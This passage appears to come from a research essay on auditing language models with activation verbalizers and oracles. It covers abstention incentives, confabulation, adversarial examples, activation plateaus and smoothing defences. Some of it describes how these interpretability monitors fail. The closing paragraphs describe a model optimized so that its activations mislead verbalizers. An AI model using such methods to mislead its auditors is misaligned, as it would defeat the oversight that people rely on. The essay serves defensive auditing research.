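
The trained model abstained on unanswerable questions much more reliably than the original. It was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, on these questions, and it kept its performance on answerable ones.

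However, these rewards teach a model to recognise unanswerable questions, not to admit ignorance. On a question that the model knows to be answerable, "I don't know" costs a point and a wrong guess costs nothing, so guessing is always better. When the model is unsure whether an answer exists, let $q$ be the probability that it does, $p$ the chance of getting it right in that case, and $r$ the reward for abstaining correctly. Abstaining is better when

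$$(1-q)\,r-q>qp, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q<\frac{r}{1+r+p}$$

With $p=0.5$ and the full reward of $r=1$, the model should abstain only if the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. An oracle trained with the same rewards would still guess whenever it predicted that the activation contained an answer it couldn't read.

Training an oracle this way also requires questions that are known to be unanswerable from the activation. Some could come from the order of the text, because an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. If a story later picks one of eight activities at random, no earlier activation can contain the choice, so "the activation does not show this" is certain to be correct. Dingeto's stories have this structure, but his NLAs named an activity anyway. Karvonen and colleagues in effect train the opposite behavior, because in some of their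 examples the oracle has to predict up to 20 later tokens, and the correct answer is always the real text.

This is still a proposal, and it covers facts that the model has not read yet but not facts that it read and the activation no longer holds. An oracle could learn to abstain by recovering the text and noticing that the fact is missing, without learning anything about what information activations lose.

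Bauer and colleagues suggest writing questions only about topics that appear in many NLA descriptions of the same activation. That should make more of the training questions answerable. But the descriptions come from one verbalizer, so they could all repeat the same wrong guess.

Another remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose. The four late-2025 frontier models they tested abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

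*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the idea on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below a threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the offered phrase rather than to the threshold.

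The models' difficulty in judging their own answers can't fully explain this. Moon also showed them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. Their average score for responding to the threshold was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, which helped only partly. The model did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often disagreed with the rule it was trained on.

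For oracles, these results favour putting the threshold outside the model, using one of the confidence measures that Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared. Moon tested an external threshold on ordinary answers. It worked well at 50% when calibrated on the test questions themselves. At 75%, when calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it did worse than offering the phrase "I abstain". If calibration can fail between two sets of trivia questions, there is little reason to expect it to hold between familiar and unfamiliar vectors.

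### Checking a claim against its source

When an ordinary model summarises a document, a reader can check the summary against the document. No one can check a description of an activation this way, because the activation is a vector of several thousand numbers. The nearest substitute is the text that produced the activation, but a claim that is false of the text can still describe the activation correctly, as may have happened with the claim about the Joseon annals. A reader who checked against the text would then reject a correct claim.

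The same difference limits how researchers can train verbalizers. A developer can reward a summariser for agreeing with the document, since agreement is the goal. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a verbalizer for agreeing with the source text could reduce unsupported claims, but warn that it would also bias descriptions away from information found only in the activation. There is some evidence for this concern, because when Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy, descriptions less often mentioned injected concepts, which were in the activation but not in the text.

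A person can resolve a disagreement between two summaries by reading the document. If two verbalizers disagree about a vector, someone has to build another test, such as a probe or an experiment that alters the activation. They also have to show that the test works on vectors of that kind, because a probe fitted to familiar activations may fail on unfamiliar ones for the same reason the verbalizer did.

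## What adversarial-robustness research adds

If a small change to a vector can completely change a verbalizer's description of it, the description is hard to trust. Researchers have studied this kind of fragility in image classifiers for more than a decade, and some of their defences come with mathematical guarantees. These defences could make a verbalizer's descriptions more stable, but they wouldn't ensure that the descriptions are true.

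### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An altered photograph can look the same as the original to a person, while the classifier confidently gives it a different label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this mainly to many tiny effects adding up.

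Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each number in a vector by a weight $w_i$ and adding the results. An attacker can change each number by at most $\epsilon$, and always chooses the direction that raises the score. With $n$ numbers and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert w_i\rvert=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

With 4,096 dimensions, an average weight size of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per dimension, the score moves by about 20. In a language model, a lead of 5 over the next token is enough for a probability of 0.99. If the changes had random signs, most would cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only about 0.3.

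A neural network isn't linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input number affects the loss $J$. They add $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ to the input. One network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes part of this explanation. It reports that networks are more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones, so a single linear formula doesn't describe the network's behavior on both the original image and the altered one. The arithmetic still shows why inputs with many dimensions are so vulnerable to harmful changes.

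Activations have many dimensions too. A verbalizer's layers normalise the vector so that its numbers are typically around 1 in size. Changing each number by 0.01 then rotates the vector by only about half a degree. Such a small rotation could in principle change the text, but this calculation doesn't show that ordinary differences between activations point in a harmful direction.

### Deliberate changes, meaningless inputs and drift

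Adversarial examples are easy to confuse with "fooling images", which resemble nothing at all. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with an evolutionary search, which made random changes and kept those that raised a classifier's confidence. The images looked like static or abstract patterns, but a digit classifier identified them as digits with 99.99% confidence. Fooling images have no correct label, and their closest equivalent for a verbalizer is a vector that did not come from any text.

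Random static did not always produce high confidence. For a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs, a search that changed individual pixels reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it exceeded 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. A search restricted to more regular patterns reached a median of 88.11%. A verbalizer might likewise write hesitantly about most random vectors and confidently about a few, so a test on random vectors could miss the worst cases. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes how ever longer input vectors can also produce high confidence, but injection prevents this by fixing the vector's length.

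The researchers also tried retraining the digit classifier with the fooling images as an extra class. It learned to recognise those images, but the search still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Training a verbalizer to label random vectors as uninformative may fail in the same way.

In ordinary drift, the data differ from the training data without anyone searching for a harmful input, as when someone applies a verbalizer to a fine-tuned copy of its target model. Torrielli and colleagues point out that training a new verbalizer for every copy would cost more than the audit, so auditors will often have to accept some drift.

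Good results on familiar vectors may not reveal drift to an auditor. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the activation oracle scored between 84% and 93% on three kinds of question it had not been trained on, where guessing would score 50%. Yet the same oracle barely beat an agent with no activations on the model that gave bad medical advice.

### On or off the natural surface

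Most combinations of pixels look like noise, so researchers often picture natural images as points on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave this surface. They used computer-generated letters, for which they knew the surface exactly, and found the point on it nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the adversarial change was nearly at right angles to the surface.

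Stutz and colleagues could also find errors along the surface, though with more difficulty. These errors came from recognisable changes to the image, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. The researchers consider them ordinary generalization errors, and training on the altered images improved accuracy on normal ones.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that natural images contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. A classifier learns to use these patterns, and a small change to the image can reverse them.

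To test this, they altered training images slightly so that a classifier assigned each one a new class, and relabelled the images to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They then trained a new classifier on these images. On normal test images from ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class got the same wrong label. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in natural images.

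The two accounts can be reconciled, because an image with a dog's shape and a cat's faint patterns can lie off the surface even if both parts are natural. But neither account covers every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

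The accounts predict different things about activations. If harmful changes move an activation off the surface, a distance measure might flag it before decoding. If a verbalizer relies on faint but real patterns, other verbalizers trained on similar activations will probably learn the same patterns and make the same mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues found this kind of transfer between image classifiers. If it also occurs between verbalizers, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is correct. A distance measure would miss errors on the surface, because ordinary text can produce the activations that cause them. The false claim about the Joseon annals is probably an error of this last kind.

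Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to a model while the model relies on such patterns. They therefore think the remedy has to include changing how the model is trained. RECAP does this in a limited way by training the target model to keep chosen facts readable.

### Regions where small changes do almost nothing

Changing a language model's activations often has little effect on its output. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved GPT-2 Large's activation from one text's value to the other's. For some pairs, the output barely changed at first, then switched abruptly and barely changed again. These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, became flatter with each layer and disappeared when the researchers held the output of the MLPs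 fixed.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* that untrained models have no stable regions, and that the boundaries between regions sharpen with training and model size. Dissimilar prompts fall into different regions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that plateaus surround real activations but not random points drawn from the same distribution.

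The effect of a change to a model's activations depends on its direction as well as its size. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the curvature of a model's loss with respect to a vector added to its activations. The curvature in the most sensitive direction they estimated was 50 to 3,727 times that in the least sensitive, across 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

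In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in six models and recorded the angle at which the output began to change substantially. Models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two. The difference is small. When a model is equally sensitive to two directions, their typical fit implies that the activation must rotate only about 5% further toward an even mixture before the output changes substantially. They think the difference looks smaller than it is because the directions are estimated imperfectly. Another possible explanation they give is that the model maps small changes back to the surface of natural activations, whatever concept those changes represent.

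The most direct evidence about unnatural vectors comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They hypothesise that a model's layers pull activations towards regions that lead to coherent text, for almost any input. To test this, they made artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Such vectors would pass a Mahalanobis distance test.

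However, real activations generally grew a little longer at each layer, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this change in length separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. After more layers, the artificial vectors began to grow like real ones, as if the model had moved them into a more natural region.

The regions also affect behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered a Llama model from English to Chinese, adjusting the steering strength so that each activation landed in the Chinese region. On text outside the tuning set, 6.6% of outputs were in the wrong language, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength.

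If a verbalizer's layers work the same way, they could pull a meaningless vector towards a familiar region, and the verbalizer would fluently describe something the vector didn't contain. Nobody has shown that this causes confabulation, and training on injected activations might change the effect. The same mechanism could also hide information, because a small but meaningful difference within a plateau might disappear before it affects the text.

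The growth measurement suggests running a suspicious vector through the target model's next few layers as a check before decoding it. Models may also detect some disturbances themselves. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models given two copies of a sentence could identify the one whose activations the researchers had disturbed. The paper speculates that the models track how far their activations are from natural ones. A verbalizer could perhaps learn to report this distance.

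### Training on perturbed activations

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each step, it looks for a harmful change to the input and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. For a verbalizer with activation $v$ and correct text $z$, it would mean minimising something like

$$\frac12 J(v,z)+\frac12\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}J(v+\delta,z)$$

where $J$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $r$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar loss with their gradient method, and the digit classifier's error on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the classifier was still wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%, so the training removed most of the errors but left the rest looking convincing.

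Adding random noise during training barely helped. The error rate stayed between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely line up with a harmful direction. Noise might still prepare a verbalizer for the small, undirected errors caused by using a slightly different target model.

The harder problem for a verbalizer is knowing whether the description $z$ is still correct after the activation is altered. A slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, but a slightly altered activation may have a different meaning. Natural activations can be only a few degrees apart, as in Kumaran and colleagues' study. Training a verbalizer to give the same description across that range could teach it to ignore the differences an auditor wants to read.

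### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against a stronger attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee for a method that runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Each copy has random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every number. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change shorter than

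$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)$, or about 0.64. A change of 0.01 in each of 4,096 dimensions also has a length of 0.64, so this guarantee would only just cover the change in the earlier example.

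The proof works by finding the most fragile classifier that fits the probabilities. With two classes, this is one that divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the change $\delta$. Moving the input by $\delta$ lowers the probability of its first answer to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This probability stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same probabilities is at least as robust, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network and would also apply to a verbalizer.

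More noise allows a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise. On photographs from 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. For a radius of 3, the guarantee covered 12% of images and ordinary accuracy was 44%.

A smoothed oracle would answer the same question about many noisy copies of an activation, whereas the agreement measure of Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp draws 20 answers from one unchanged vector. Twenty noisy copies would support only a modest guarantee. Even if the oracle gave the same answer for all of them, this would show with 95% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.86, which gives a radius of 0.54 at $\sigma=0.5$.

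The noise would have to be scaled to the activation's length, because Karvonen and colleagues rescale every vector before injection. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of 0.5 per dimension has a total length of about 32. It would rotate an activation of length 32 by about 45 degrees, while the guaranteed radius of 0.64 would cover a rotation of only about 1 degree. The same noise would barely change the direction of an activation of length 1,000.

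The vote also needs answers that can match. It would work for a secret word or a yes-or-no question, but two NLA descriptions are rarely identical, so researchers would first have to reduce each one to a single answer, such as whether it mentions a test.

### Robust but ungrounded

A decoder that writes the same false sentence for every nearby vector is robust but ungrounded. If it writes that sentence for every possible vector, $p_A$ is 1 and the guaranteed radius is infinite, even though the decoder ignores its input. Cohen and colleagues note that the radius can be infinite only for a classifier that gives the same answer almost everywhere.

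A correct answer can have a much smaller radius than a wrong one. Suppose the secret word "blue" shifts the activation by 0.3 along one direction, and an oracle answers "blue" whenever the shift it measures exceeds 0.15. With $\sigma=0.5$, it answers "blue" for 62% of the noisy copies, and the radius is only 0.15. Another oracle that always answers "secret" has an infinite radius, so ranking answers by robustness would favor it even though its answer is wrong.

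Some real errors are stable in this way. Jakkli and colleagues' oracle gave "the number 10" for four arithmetic problems with different answers, so small changes to the activations would probably not have altered its output. The false mentions of "book" in 40% of descriptions are a less clear case, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counts a description if any of its four samples contains the word. If the samples were independent, each would contain "book" only about 12% of the time, and a majority vote would usually remove the word.

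Testing whether a decoder's claim is grounded in the activation also requires changing the activation's meaning. The decoder should still make the claim after small changes that preserve that meaning, but it should become less likely to make the claim when researchers substitute an activation from a text where the claim is false. A decoder that always outputs the same sentence passes the first test and fails the second. A decoder that uses words as a private code could pass both, so researchers still have to check that the words are true.

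An activation can change even when its description and the target model's behaviour remain stable. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that a model's hidden states can shift a lot while its output changes only slightly.

### Errors that need no adversary

The analogy with adversarial examples doesn't hold for most confabulation. An attack starts from an input that the model gets right and changes it slightly until the model gets it wrong. When an activation doesn't identify the king in a passage, the verbalizer may be unable to name him correctly from any nearby vector either. Smoothing would then take a majority vote over many vectors that all lack the name, and the result would be whichever king is most likely under the language prior.

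These errors are also common on ordinary text. The Claude NLAs produced many false details from activations that nobody had tampered with, and the blind spots in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* were a side effect of training rather than the result of an attack. Defences against the worst nearby vector don't help when the information was missing from the start or the decoder never learned to read it.

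The analogy is more useful when the vector or the model has been selected for its effect on the verbalizer. A model can be optimized so that its activations mislead verbalizers. The average error rate on ordinary models would then be a poor guide to the risk, and auditors would need to test their verbalizers on the hardest cases they can find.
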